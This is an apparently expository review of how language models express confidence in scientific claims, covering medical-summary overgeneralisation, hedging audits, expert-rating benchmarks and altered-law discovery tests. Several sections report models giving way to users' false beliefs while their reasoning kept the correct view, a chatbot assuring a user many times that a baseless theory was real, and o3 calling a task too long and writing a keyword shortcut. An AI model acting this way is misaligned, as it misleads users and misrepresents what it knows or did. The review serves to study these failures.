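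Peters and Chin-Yee also compared some models' summaries of medical articles with summaries that experts wrote for other experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The ratio of percentages would be smaller. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had broad conclusions, about 68% of the models' would.

These percentages overstate the number of serious errors. Changing "lowered" to "lowers" is often harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not check whether the evidence justified the broader claims. But leaving out a dose or a patient group can lead a doctor to treat people whom the trial didn't cover. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that the people who rate models' answers during training prefer confident, widely applicable statements, though they didn't test this. The odds of a broad conclusion were also 76% lower at the least random setting than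 at a commonly used one.

Models may also trust broad claims too much when they read them. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Generics in science communication* that models gave scientific conclusions higher ratings than both laypeople and experts did, including unqualified conclusions such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events".

### Stating disputed claims without a hedge

Experts still disagree about whether seed oils cause inflammation and why Bronze Age civilizations collapsed. A model that states one view on such a question as fact is overconfident, even if that view turns out to be right. Someone who asks about seed oils might change their diet because of the answer.

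*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated way to find contested topics on which a model doesn't hedge. An auditor model guesses a type of contested question on which the target model won't hedge, writes 20 such questions and sends them to the target. A program then checks each answer for hedging words. The researchers expect a well-calibrated model to hedge on contested topics at least 67% of the time, so the audit looks for topics where clearly more than 33% of answers contain no hedge.

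An auditor that makes many guesses will find some patterns by luck, so the method assigns each guess an e-value, which is like the amount a gambler ends up with after starting with $1 and betting against the assumption that the target hedges often enough. If the assumption is true, the gambler can't expect to end up with more than $1, so a much larger amount is evidence against it. Suppose the auditor has tested 20 guesses, and on average at most 10% of the patterns it reports should be false. In the basic version of the rule, it can report a single pattern if that pattern's e-value is at least 200, or ten patterns if each has an e-value of at least 20.

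The audit of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, found about 12 patterns per run, and nearly all of them held up when each was tested on 100 new questions. When the auditor instead asked gpt-4o-mini to describe its own behavior, the model listed an average of 7.5 patterns per run, and fewer than one of them held up. Asking a model when it hedges is therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

Counting hedging words is crude, though, because an answer that sets out both sides of a dispute can fail for lacking a "perhaps", and a long answer passes if it contains one "may". The researchers also designed the test to cover settled topics, where hedging would be a mistake, but they report results only for contested ones.

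### Treating settled questions as open

Outdated text can make a model too doubtful as well as too sure. Of the 512 medical questions on which Cochrane changed its verdict, 237 went from "not enough information" to an answer, which was the most common change, while 160 went from an answer to "not enough information." A model that repeats the 2011 review of antibiotics for children would tell a parent that nobody knows whether they work, although the later review supports them with reservations. The parent might then pass up a useful treatment.

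A more familiar worry is false balance, in which a model presents an established finding and its rejection as about equally credible. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, looked for this in 135,000 answers from three small open models to questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution. Some users were neutral and others voiced doubt. False balance hardly appeared, even when the user was strongly sceptical. That is reassuring, but developers have more reason to train models carefully on these famous controversies than on less publicized questions.

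### Giving way to a persistent user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, measured it in long conversations. They took 100 questions that each rested on a false belief, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight (sensors in the road detect the car's metal). Another language model played a user who held the belief, never conceded, and made a new argument in every message. Each conversation ended after 25 turns, or earlier if the model being tested asserted the false belief in its own voice as a general truth.

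| Model | Gave way within 5 turns | Gave way within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |

These figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model did not give the correct position even in its first answer. They also depend on judgments by Claude Sonnet 5, which agreed with a human annotator on 86% of a sample. But neither problem comes close to explaining the rise between turns 5 and 25.

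The models often gave way even though the reasoning they wrote before replying still contained the correct position. Among the cases with readable reasoning that Tang and colleagues analyzed, this happened in 50% to 89%. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro described agreement as a lie in its reasoning and planned a correction, but left the correction out of its reply. The kind of pressure also matters. In these conversations, emotional appeals were the tactic most associated with a model weakening its position. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested five models that handle images as well as text, found that flatly stating a wrong answer worked better than appealing to authority or to what other people think.

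Users can therefore learn little from the model's agreement. If we assume that a model always ends up agreeing with users who are right, then Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement within 25 turns of this kind of pressure raises the odds that the user is right by a factor of only 1/0.97, or about 1.03. For GPT-5.6 Terra the factor is about 1.5. Most real users give up sooner than the simulated one, and scientific theories have far more text behind them than facts about traffic lights. The effect on an ordinary conversation about physics is therefore probably smaller, though someone with a theory of their own may well keep arguing for 25 turns.

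### Praising a user's own theory

The New York Times described such a case in August 2025. A corporate recruiter near Toronto asked ChatGPT a question about pi, then shared some loose ideas about numbers and time. ChatGPT told him that he had found a new kind of mathematics, and later that it could break widely used encryption. He spent about 300 hours on the conversation over three weeks and tried to warn the authorities. He asked more than 50 times whether any of it was real, and ChatGPT reassured him. He stopped believing it after he described the work to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance of it being real at close to zero.

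After dozens of replies that call an idea a breakthrough, a model is likely to produce another, and training on ratings from people who like agreement makes this more likely. When the newspaper gave parts of the conversation to other companies' models, including one of Google's, they went along with the theory too. The chatbot that finally disagreed probably did so because it had started afresh. A user who wants a second opinion is therefore better off opening a new conversation and describing the theory as someone else's. We can't tell from a single case how often this happens, but the case does show that asking the same model again, even 50 times, can be useless as a check.

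### Writing one-sided doubt on request

Models can also produce doubt on request. In March 2025 the journal *Science of Climate Change* published a paper that listed Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, as lead author. The paper argued that natural causes explain recent warming better than human emissions do. Its human coauthors included Willie Soon, an astrophysicist who has long disputed that people are the main cause of climate change. Climate scientists responded that the paper relied on work other researchers had already refuted.

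People who shared the paper treated the AI's authorship as a sign of objectivity, but a model asked to write a critical reassessment will usually write one. If other coauthors had asked the same model to defend the accepted view, it could have done so just as fluently. Since the request largely determines the conclusion, the model's authorship is almost no evidence that the conclusion is true. Any support has to come from the paper's data and arguments, which can be judged without considering who or what wrote them. Treating the model as an impartial referee mainly harms readers who can't evaluate the data and arguments themselves.

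### Where the freed probability goes

People who propose a rival to an accepted theory often point out that science has been wrong before. That is a good reason to be less confident in some theories, but it gives almost no support to any particular rival.

Suppose that a model gives an accepted theory T a credence of 0.95, and that a user proposes a theory U that is incompatible with it. The credence in U is then the chance that T is false multiplied by the chance that U is true if T is false:

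P(U) = P(not T) × P(U | not T)

Suppose the second factor, the chance that the user's theory is true if the accepted theory T is false, is 0.002. That is generous to most home-made theories. The user then recites the history of phlogiston, caloric and the ether, and the model lowers its credence in T to 0.80, which raises the chance that T is false from 0.05 to 0.20. The second factor stays the same, because those old failures give no evidence about which alternative is right.

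| Hypothesis | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| The accepted theory | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| The user's theory | 0.0001 | 0.0004 |
| Something else | 0.0499 | 0.1996 |

The user's theory is four times as probable as before, but its credence has risen by only 0.0003, while the accepted theory's has fallen by 0.15. Most of the rest of that 0.15 goes to the catch-all hypothesis, that the truth is something nobody has proposed, and some goes to other known rivals. Raising the user's theory to a credence of even 0.1 would take evidence about 280 times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. A precise prediction that came true and that no other theory made could be evidence that strong, but more examples of past mistakes could not.

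The historical record even counts against many home-made theories. General relativity reproduced the successes of Newton's theory. A rival that can't do the same for today's accepted theory deserves less than its share of the probability freed by lowering confidence in that theory. So does a rival that scientists have already tested and rejected. Some outsiders have been right, as the user could fairly answer, but they were right about particular things, and the evidence for those things should have persuaded people.

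A model can, without contradicting itself, tell a user that the accepted theory has a one in five chance of being false and that the user's own theory is almost certainly wrong. A sycophantic model is likely to give only the first half of that answer.

### The same model can make both errors

How sure a model sounds can depend on the topic and on who is asking. Cheon asked the same questions and changed only the user's attitude. When the user was strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama-3.1-8B used nearly three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus as it did with a neutral user. On vaccines, the same model rebutted myths slightly less strongly when the user was sceptical. A worried user made almost no difference.

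Both changes are calibration errors, even though the first happens to favor the truth. A stranger's doubts are almost no evidence about the climate, so a calibrated model would express the same confidence to a sceptic as to anyone else. But Cheon measured the wording of answers, and a model might reasonably explain the consensus at greater length to someone who doubts it without being more confident in it.

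The errors diverged further in longer conversations. As the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama's statements of established facts weakened by 0.38 on a judge's scale from 0 to 3, while its rebuttals of myths strengthened by 0.50. The average over all the answers barely changed, so it would have hidden both shifts. Mistral-7B seemed unaffected by scepticism in single exchanges. But when Cheon tested whether the models' internal states reflected the user's attitude, a simple classifier could tell sceptical from neutral users every time in the other two models and only 72% of the time in Mistral. Mistral may have seemed steady only because its internal states barely reflected the scepticism. The three models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

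A model can be both stubborn and oversensitive on the same question. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city, then gave them advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy. Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, changed its answer 32.5% of the time when it couldn't see its first answer, but only 13.1% of the time when it could. Seeing its first answer made the model more confident but gave it no new information about the city.

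The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, and less weight to advice that agreed with them. Bayes' rule specifies how much advice should count. If a model is 80% sure of its answer and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other answer, the model's confidence should fall to 63%, and it should keep its answer. If the adviser agrees, its confidence should rise to 90%.

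A model that changes its answer under pressure doesn't necessarily become less confident, either. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, asked Llama-3.1-8B trivia and science questions, then sent it a persuasive message urging it to change its answer. The model changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On one set of questions, the expected calibration error of its internal probabilities rose from 6 to 26 percentage points, because the model was far too confident in its new answers.

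Training a model to hedge more, or to change its answers less often when users disagree, would therefore reduce some of these errors and increase others. A model that hedged more about everything would do better on seed oils but worse on vaccine safety. A model that never changed its answers would resist the simulated user with the false belief about traffic lights, but it would also ignore a user who had read the 2019 review of antibiotics.

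## Do models report the confidence that experts hold?

To judge whether a model is too sure or too doubtful, we need a standard to compare it with. The truth about a theory may take centuries to emerge, so some researchers use expert judgment instead. They take a claim that experts have rated, hide the rating, and ask a model to supply it. Two international bodies have published enough ratings for this: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the United Nations, and the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization.

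### How the IPCC and IARC rate claims

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's rules for stating confidence in a finding. Each chapter's authors judge whether the evidence for a finding is limited, medium or robust, and whether agreement about it is low, medium or high. They combine the two judgments into one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. In its sixth assessment, for example, the IPCC had only low confidence in long-term trends in the number of tropical cyclones. More evidence and more agreement should both raise the level, but there is no formula.

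The guidance tells readers not to treat these levels as probabilities, and it provides a separate scale for likelihood, on which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. Nobody can calculate a Brier score from "high confidence", so a model that reproduces the levels agrees with the experts but may or may not be calibrated. The guidance also lets authors state a finding as plain fact when the evidence is overwhelming, as the sixth assessment did for the claim that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Some of the most secure claims in climate science therefore have no confidence label for a model to reproduce.

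IARC rates "agents", which include chemicals, viruses and occupations, by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer. Under IARC's *Preamble* (2019), Group 1 agents cause cancer in humans, and there is usually sufficient evidence of this from human studies. An agent generally goes in Group 2A ("probably carcinogenic") if it has at least two of three kinds of support: limited evidence in humans, sufficient evidence in animals, and strong evidence about a mechanism. With only one of these, it generally goes in Group 2B ("possibly carcinogenic"). Group 3 agents are "not classifiable", often because of large gaps in the research, so they aren't necessarily safe. The groups also don't measure how dangerous an agent is. Processed meat and tobacco smoking are both in Group 1, although smoking causes far more cancer.

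### Guessing a hidden rating

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *ClimateX*, collected 8,094 sentences from the IPCC's sixth assessment that ended with a confidence level in parentheses, and set 300 aside for testing. Each model had to choose whether a sentence's confidence level was low, medium, high or very high. "Very low" was left out because it hardly ever appears in the final reports. They repeated the test on newer models in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025).

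| Who or what answered | Correct ratings |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| Small classifier trained on the other 7,794 sentences | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| Keyword program written by OpenAI's o3 | 40.7% |
| Three non-experts | 36.2% |
| "High" every time | 33.3% |

Experts had rated 100 of the 300 test claims "high", so always answering "high" scores 33.3%. The three volunteers, who had been to college but weren't scientists, scored only slightly better than that. Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 46 more claims right than always answering "high" would. With 300 claims, each score has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so the table doesn't reliably rank models whose scores are close. It also doesn't show much progress since 2023, when GPT-4 scored 47.0% after seeing four examples.

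The keyword program scored above the volunteers without using any knowledge of climate science. When o3 received all 300 claims at once, it responded that the task was too long and eventually wrote this short program, which answered "high" if a sentence contained "very likely", "medium" if it contained "suggest", and "low" if it contained "unlikely". The trained classifier, which beat every model that had no web search, has only 355 million parameters and probably relied heavily on how IPCC authors write. A good score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned how strong the research is.

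The 2023 prompt told the model that climate scientists had rated the statement and asked, "What is their confidence level?" This tests whether a model knows what experts think, not how confident the model is or sounds. A model could correctly answer "low" and still state the same claim as fact when a user asks about the climate. The audit of hedging described earlier comes closer to testing how models present claims to users, but it has no expert ratings for comparison.

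### Overconfidence or trouble telling claims apart?

Lacombe and colleagues measured overconfidence by scoring the four levels from 0 for "low" to 3 for "very high" and comparing each model's average answer with the experts' average. Most models were too high. Meta's Llama 3 70B was 0.44 levels above the experts, Gemini 2.5 Flash was 0.27 above at its most accurate setting, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was only 0.07 above.

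The study also found that models overestimate confidence specifically on claims that experts rated low or medium. The scale limits what this finding shows, because models could only err upward on claims rated "low", the bottom level, and downward on those rated "very high", the top. The 2023 study gives the average answers for each level.

| Experts' rating | Experts' score | GPT-4's average | Non-experts' average |
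|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.06 | 1.46 |
| Medium | 1 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| High | 2 | 1.88 | 1.89 |
| Very high | 3 | 1.98 | 1.88 |

Someone who answered at random would average 1.5 in every row. GPT-4 was about one level too high on the least certain claims and about one level too low on the most certain ones, so its average over the whole test was only about 0.1 levels too high. Its main problem was that it couldn't tell more certain claims from less certain ones. Users who ask about claims at either extreme are still misled, and training the model to sound less sure of everything would not fix this.

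Newer models make a similar mistake about their own answers. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Their confidence varied less than their accuracy did. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Brier scores of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random and reports its actual chance of being right. Both studies used questions with known answers, so they don't show how accurately 2026 models report climate scientists' confidence. Those models are much more capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro and may well score above 48.7% on the IPCC claims.

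### Does longer reasoning help?

Lacombe and colleagues varied the limit on how many tokens Gemini 2.5 Flash could write in its reasoning before answering, from zero to 24,576. With no reasoning, the model got 41.7% of the IPCC ratings right. Limits of 64 to 192 tokens raised this to as much as 45.0%, but at 768 tokens it fell to 35.7%, and at the maximum it was 41.7% again. The model's average rating rose from 6% above the experts' average with no reasoning to 21% above it at 384 tokens.

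The researchers ran the same test on 1,053 agents that IARC had classified. With reasoning, accuracy fell from 66.9% to about 62%, and the overestimate grew from 16% to 36%.

The paper concludes that longer reasoning consistently makes calibration worse, but its accuracy figures don't support "consistently". On the IPCC claims, the model did no worse with the longest reasoning than with none, and most of the differences are within the margin of error. The rise in confidence is better supported because it appeared in both sets of claims. The researchers suggest that long chains of reasoning may add spurious or circular arguments. But they tested different reasoning limits on only one model, which is now old, and Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models gave more nuanced estimates of their own confidence. We therefore can't assume that longer reasoning makes calibration worse in today's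 models.

The cancer scores look better than the climate scores partly because the IARC list is lopsided. IARC's current database has 135 agents in Group 1, 98 in Group 2A, 329 in Group 2B and 498 in Group 3, so a model that always answered "Group 3" would be right about 47% of the time. Many websites also reproduce the classifications, so a model may have memorized them. The groups also fit poorly on a scale of confidence. A model that places a barely studied chemical in Group 2B instead of Group 3 counts as overconfident, though it may only have misjudged how much research there is.

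### What the web search found

With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the IPCC claims rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack access to the right evidence. A simpler explanation is that searching for a test sentence could return the answer, because the sentences come from public reports that give the rating directly after each one. The paper doesn't report checking for this.

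The experts' inconsistency makes the simpler explanation, that the model found the published label, more likely. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed IPCC authors about the guidance on confidence. Among the physical scientists, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with only 50% of the engineers. When the survey described a finding with robust evidence but low agreement, 14% of respondents declined to give it any confidence level. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the scale inconsistently in the fifth assessment. A model that weighed the research for itself should often differ from the published rating by a level, as another group of experts might, so it would be less likely to match nearly nine ratings in ten.

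Researchers could test this by blocking every page that quotes the IPCC reports, or by using ratings that the IPCC hasn't published yet. Even without search, models may remember the ratings from their training data. In 2023, OpenAI's models were better at telling confidence levels apart in the one report published before GPT-3.5's knowledge cutoff than in the two published after it. But that report also covered a different subject, the physical science of the climate, so memory may not fully explain the difference.

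*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what searching the research literature can do. The researchers took claims from databases that experts maintain and asked models whether the literature supports or refutes each one. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the experts on 406 claims in molecular biology, such as whether one protein directly activates another.

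| What the model had to go on | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| Its memory | About 55% |
| Five abstracts from a search | 52% |
| One abstract chosen by experts | 60% |
| Repeated searches with a running record of the facts found | About 78% |

Always answering "supported" would also have agreed with the experts 55% of the time, so a single search added nothing, but repeated searching helped a lot. The model also tended to be too doubtful, often calling a claim false rather than uncertain when it found no clear support in the abstracts. These verdicts are simpler than the IPCC's levels, so the percentages can't be compared directly with 89.3%. But they suggest that judging a claim from the papers themselves is harder than the IPCC result implies.

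### Ratings for whole theories

The IPCC and IARC mostly rate single findings. The closest thing to a rating for a whole theory would be a survey of scientists. In June 2023 the philosopher Peter Vickers and his colleagues asked 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries how far they agreed, on a five-point scale, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19, and 6,807 replied. Answering took about ten seconds, so the group could repeat the survey with other statements, including some about theories, and track how opinion changes.

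Testers could ask a model how much it agrees with a statement, or ask it to predict how the scientists responded to that statement. Only the predictions can be checked against the scientists' actual answers, and a model that predicts those answers well might still take a different position itself.

The share of scientists who accept a theory is also different from how confident they are in it. If 95% accept a theory, each of those scientists might have a credence of 0.99 in it or only 0.8. A survey that asked scientists for probabilities would be more useful for testing calibration, though many might find it hard to assign one to evolution or general relativity.

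The statement also has to make clear what scientists agree on. In 2025 the journal *Nature* surveyed more than 1,100 researchers about quantum mechanics, whose predictions almost no physicist doubts. About 36% favored the Copenhagen interpretation (roughly, that the theory gives the chances of measurement results but doesn't describe what happens between measurements). Another 15% favored the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result happens in some branch of reality. A single rating for "quantum mechanics" would hide the disagreement over interpretation. A model that reflected expert opinion would report near certainty in the theory's tested predictions but would not present either interpretation as settled.

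### When the experts are wrong together

A model's confidence can be wrong because it differs from the experts' confidence, or because the experts' confidence is too high or too low. Hiding the label reveals only the first kind of error, even if the ratings capture the experts' confidence perfectly.

The leading physicists of 1880 were nearly certain that the ether existed, and a model that matched their confidence would have been too. Suppose experts give each of a large set of theoretical claims a credence of 0.95, but only 80% of the claims are true. A model that copies the experts gets a perfect score on the label test, and its expected Brier score is (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.80 × 0.20, or about 0.18. A model that answers 0.80 looks underconfident on the label test but has a better expected Brier score, 0.16. Training this second model to match expert ratings would make its calibration worse.

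In the IPCC's own guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups of experts tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors each write down their own estimate before the discussion starts. They also warn that experts underestimate the uncertainty that comes from an incomplete understanding of a system or from competing ways of thinking about it. This is close to the problem of unconceived alternatives, which more agreement among experts does not solve.

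For most questions, though, a model should start from the experts' rating. Climate scientists usually know far more about tropical cyclones than their critics do, and a model that departs from their rating without a specific reason is more likely to be wrong than they are. A user who asks what scientists think also needs to be told the experts' view, even if it later turns out to be mistaken. A model has more reason to depart from the experts' rating on deep theoretical claims, where experts have more often been wrong together. Any departure should be based on a track record or on evidence the experts have neglected.

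Some expert ratings are old enough to have a track record. IARC has classified agents since 1971, and its database keeps ratings that later reviews replaced. Researchers could count how many "possibly carcinogenic" agents later moved up to Group 1 or down to Group 3, and use the results to judge how much to trust a new rating. They would have to allow for how IARC chooses which agents to review again. New evidence is one of the main reasons, so those agents are more likely than the rest to change groups.

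## Do models follow evidence that contradicts accepted theory?

Researchers can test how a model responds to evidence by giving it some and checking whether its credence moves in the right direction and by the right amount. Comparing its confidence with experts' ratings can't show how it would respond if new evidence went against the experts. The right change in credence is sometimes very small even when the evidence looks dramatic, so a model whose credence barely moves isn't necessarily ignoring the evidence.

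### When holding firm is right

In September 2011, physicists working on OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, reported that neutrinos from CERN, 730 kilometers away, had reached them faster than light could have. Neutrinos are particles with very little mass that pass through rock almost unhindered. They seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) too early, far more than random measurement error could explain. If special relativity is right, neutrinos can't travel faster than light.

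Suppose a physicist had put the chance that neutrinos can travel faster than light at one in a million, and the chance that such an experiment has a hidden fault that would produce this result at one in a thousand. The result would be likely under either explanation and would almost never occur otherwise. After seeing it, the physicist should conclude that one of the two is almost certainly true, and that a fault is still 1,000 times more likely than faster-than-light neutrinos.

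| Explanation | Credence before the report | Credence after |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrinos can travel faster than light | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| The experiment has a hidden fault | 1 in 1,000 | About 999 in 1,000 |
| Neither | About 999 in 1,000 | Near 0 |

The physicist's credence in faster-than-light neutrinos has risen a thousandfold, but the physicist is still 99.9% sure that there are none. The priors are rough guesses, and someone who thought such faults were ten times rarer would now put the chance at about 1 in 100. Older evidence also counted against the claim. In 1987, neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light-years away reached Earth about three hours before its light did. If they had been as fast as OPERA's neutrinos seemed to be, they would have arrived about four years early. They had much less energy than OPERA's, however, so the comparison is not exact.

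In November 2011 CERN sent neutrinos in much shorter pulses, which made it easier to match each arrival to a departure. The neutrinos still seemed early, but this repeat used the same timing equipment. When the OPERA group checked that equipment, they found a loose fiber-optic cable between a GPS receiver and the experiment's main clock. Because it was loose, the time signal reached the clock about 73 nanoseconds late. A smaller fault in the clock partly offset the delay. The group then looked at old records of cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both OPERA and a neighboring detector, and found that OPERA's times had been off by about the same amount since 2008. In 2012 OPERA and three other detectors at Gran Sasso timed the neutrinos again, and none measured them traveling faster than light.

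Holding firm was right in this case because another explanation was much more likely than new physics, but it would have stopped being right if independent evidence had kept coming in. If a second laboratory had found the same early arrival using its own equipment, with the same one in a thousand chance of a fault that would produce that result, the physicist's credence in faster-than-light neutrinos should have risen to about 0.5. A third such result should have raised it to about 0.999. Likewise, by 1900, decades of failed searches were evidence against the unseen planet that was supposed to explain Mercury's orbit.

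### Measuring whether belief moves by the right amount

A credence can be wrong because the prior was wrong, or because the evidence moved it too far or not far enough. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) measured both errors. Their test, EDB-Bio, uses 96,000 biological hypotheses that researchers had already tested directly.

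A typical hypothesis is that a drug makes a specific gene more active in a specific line of cancer cells. The researchers withhold the experiment that tested this, give the model up to 16 other results, and ask for the probability that the hypothesis is true. Some of these results are highly relevant, such as the drug's effect on the same gene in other cells, and others are irrelevant. In part of the test, the researchers add the results one at a time and ask for a new probability after each.

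Given one true and one false hypothesis, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 assigned the true one the higher probability about three times in four. But on average neither model beat the Brier score of 0.25 that always answering 50% would get, and their probabilities were mostly too low.

| Brier score (lower is better) | Drugs' effects on genes | Genes that cancer cells need | Genetic variants and traits | Average |
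|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.339 | 0.268 | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.338 | 0.292 | 0.202 | 0.277 |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Qwen3 before extra training | 0.363 | 0.286 | 0.351 | 0.334 |
| Qwen3 after extra training | 0.215 | 0.179 | 0.186 | 0.193 |

The low probabilities may have been partly justified. In the original data on drugs and on genes that cancer cells need, only about one measurement in ten shows a real effect, but the researchers chose hypotheses so that half would be true. A model that accounts for how rarely a drug affects any given gene will start with a low credence, which would be right in a laboratory but is too low for this test. If 10% of hypotheses are true and the evidence for one justifies a credence of 20%, the same evidence would justify 69% if half were true. As this explanation predicts, both models did best on genetic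 variants, where the source data are mostly confirmed effects. But the explanation is probably incomplete, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly.

Igoe and colleagues measured how strongly a model reacts to evidence, whatever credence it starts from, by comparing changes in odds. Suppose a result leads a model to quadruple its odds on a hypothesis. If the reaction is the right size, hypotheses that get this boost should prove true at four times the odds of hypotheses that started from the same credence and got no boost. The model has overreacted if their odds are only twice as high, and underreacted if they are eight times as high.

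The researchers summarize this comparison as a slope, which is 1 when reactions are the right size, less than 1 for overreaction and more than 1 for underreaction. A model that quadruples its odds when it should double them has a slope of 0.5, because 4 to the power 0.5 is 2. Before extra training, every model overreacted. The open model Qwen3, answering without written reasoning, had a slope of 0.13. When a result led it to multiply its odds by 10, the right factor was about 1.35. The two leading models overreacted less. Part of the measured overreaction is noise. A model may answer 30% to a question and 40% when asked again, and the method can't distinguish such random changes from reactions to evidence.

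A model can therefore be underconfident in most hypotheses and still overreact to single results. Its reactions can also partly cancel out. After all 16 results, Claude Opus 5's odds had moved toward the truth by a factor of only about 1.4 on average, less than any other model's. It also gave too much weight to summaries of a drug's effects across all genes, relative to measurements of the gene in question.

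Training Qwen3 with a reward based on the Brier score, a proper scoring rule that rewards honest credences, raised its slope from 0.13 to 0.89, close to the ideal. Another version, trained on two of the three fields and tested on the third, kept more than half of the improvement in calibration but almost none of the improvement in ranking. It may have learned little more than that half of the hypotheses in this test are true, so even the calibration might not carry over to a new field with a different share of true hypotheses.

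None of these hypotheses conflicts with an accepted theory. A surprising result about one gene in one cell line doesn't change the rest of biology. Researchers have built simulated worlds in which a basic law is different, to see what models do when the evidence contradicts the accepted law.

### Worlds with different laws

In an altered-law test, a model experiments in a simulated world and tries to work out its laws. The model can't recall the answer from a textbook, but the researchers know it. In *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes*, ARIA (2026), a British research funding agency, introduced an AI system called Albert and five such worlds, based on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each world has about five hidden rules, and Albert has up to 24 hours to find them with simulated instruments.

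ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) reports that Albert found all five rules in the chemistry world when running on GPT-5.5, but only two on Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the ecology, physics and genetics worlds, neither model found more than three. Scores had risen sharply over the previous six months. But they come from the best of three runs and include no penalty for wrong rules, so a model could have confidently proposed many false laws and still scored well. The scores are therefore fairly good evidence that models can think of unfamiliar laws, but almost no evidence about whether they can tell which of their proposals to believe.

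*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard. In its 22 worlds, particles move under unusual forces. In some, gravity fades abnormally fast with distance. Others have invisible particles or an extra dimension. The model decides where to place test particles, observes how they move, and submits a written explanation and a program that predicts their motion. It passes only if its predictions are accurate and another model, using a rubric written by people, rates the explanation at 0.9 or higher.

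Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the time on a single attempt, and passed half of the worlds at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% of the time on a single attempt, and passed 36% of the worlds at least once in five. Both models did worst on worlds with something hidden in them. Wiemann and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to too little experimentation. In one world the force changed over time, and a model missed this because it took measurements at too few different times.

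The two models also used additional evidence differently. GPT-5.5 gave the better explanations with up to eight rounds of experiments, but its explanations hardly improved after the fourth round, even though its predictions kept getting more accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 kept improving and overtook it at 16 rounds. The researchers think that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its numbers. When it failed, it usually hadn't considered the right kind of law at all. This is a small-scale example of the problem of unconceived alternatives, since a model that only adjusts the numbers in a theory without invisible particles will never discover that they exist.

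### Accurate predictions without the right formula

A model may fail to find an altered law because it sticks with the familiar one or because the altered law is hard to find. To separate these explanations, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, paired each real law with an altered version that has the same inputs and instruments. Twenty of the pairs start from classical laws. For example, the time a real pendulum takes to swing back and forth depends on its length and not on the mass of the bob, but one of the changes to the pendulum law makes the mass matter.

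In one version of the test, the model gets four measurements chosen in advance and has to write down the exact formula. On the real classical laws, the paper reports an average success rate of 58.6%, although the figures in its table for the nine models average 52.4%. On the altered laws, all nine models scored zero. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the real laws keeps the models from accepting the altered ones.

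The figure of zero understates how well the strongest models did, because it counts only exact formulas. When GPT-6 Astra could choose its own experiments, it wrote the exact altered law in 1.7% of runs, but its formula predicted new measurements within the permitted error in 95% of them. GPT-5.5 never found an exact altered law but predicted accurately in 85% of runs. The researchers checked that the real laws fail the prediction test in the altered worlds, so a model that kept using the familiar law couldn't have passed. The strongest models followed the evidence and found a good approximation, often by fitting a flexible curve.

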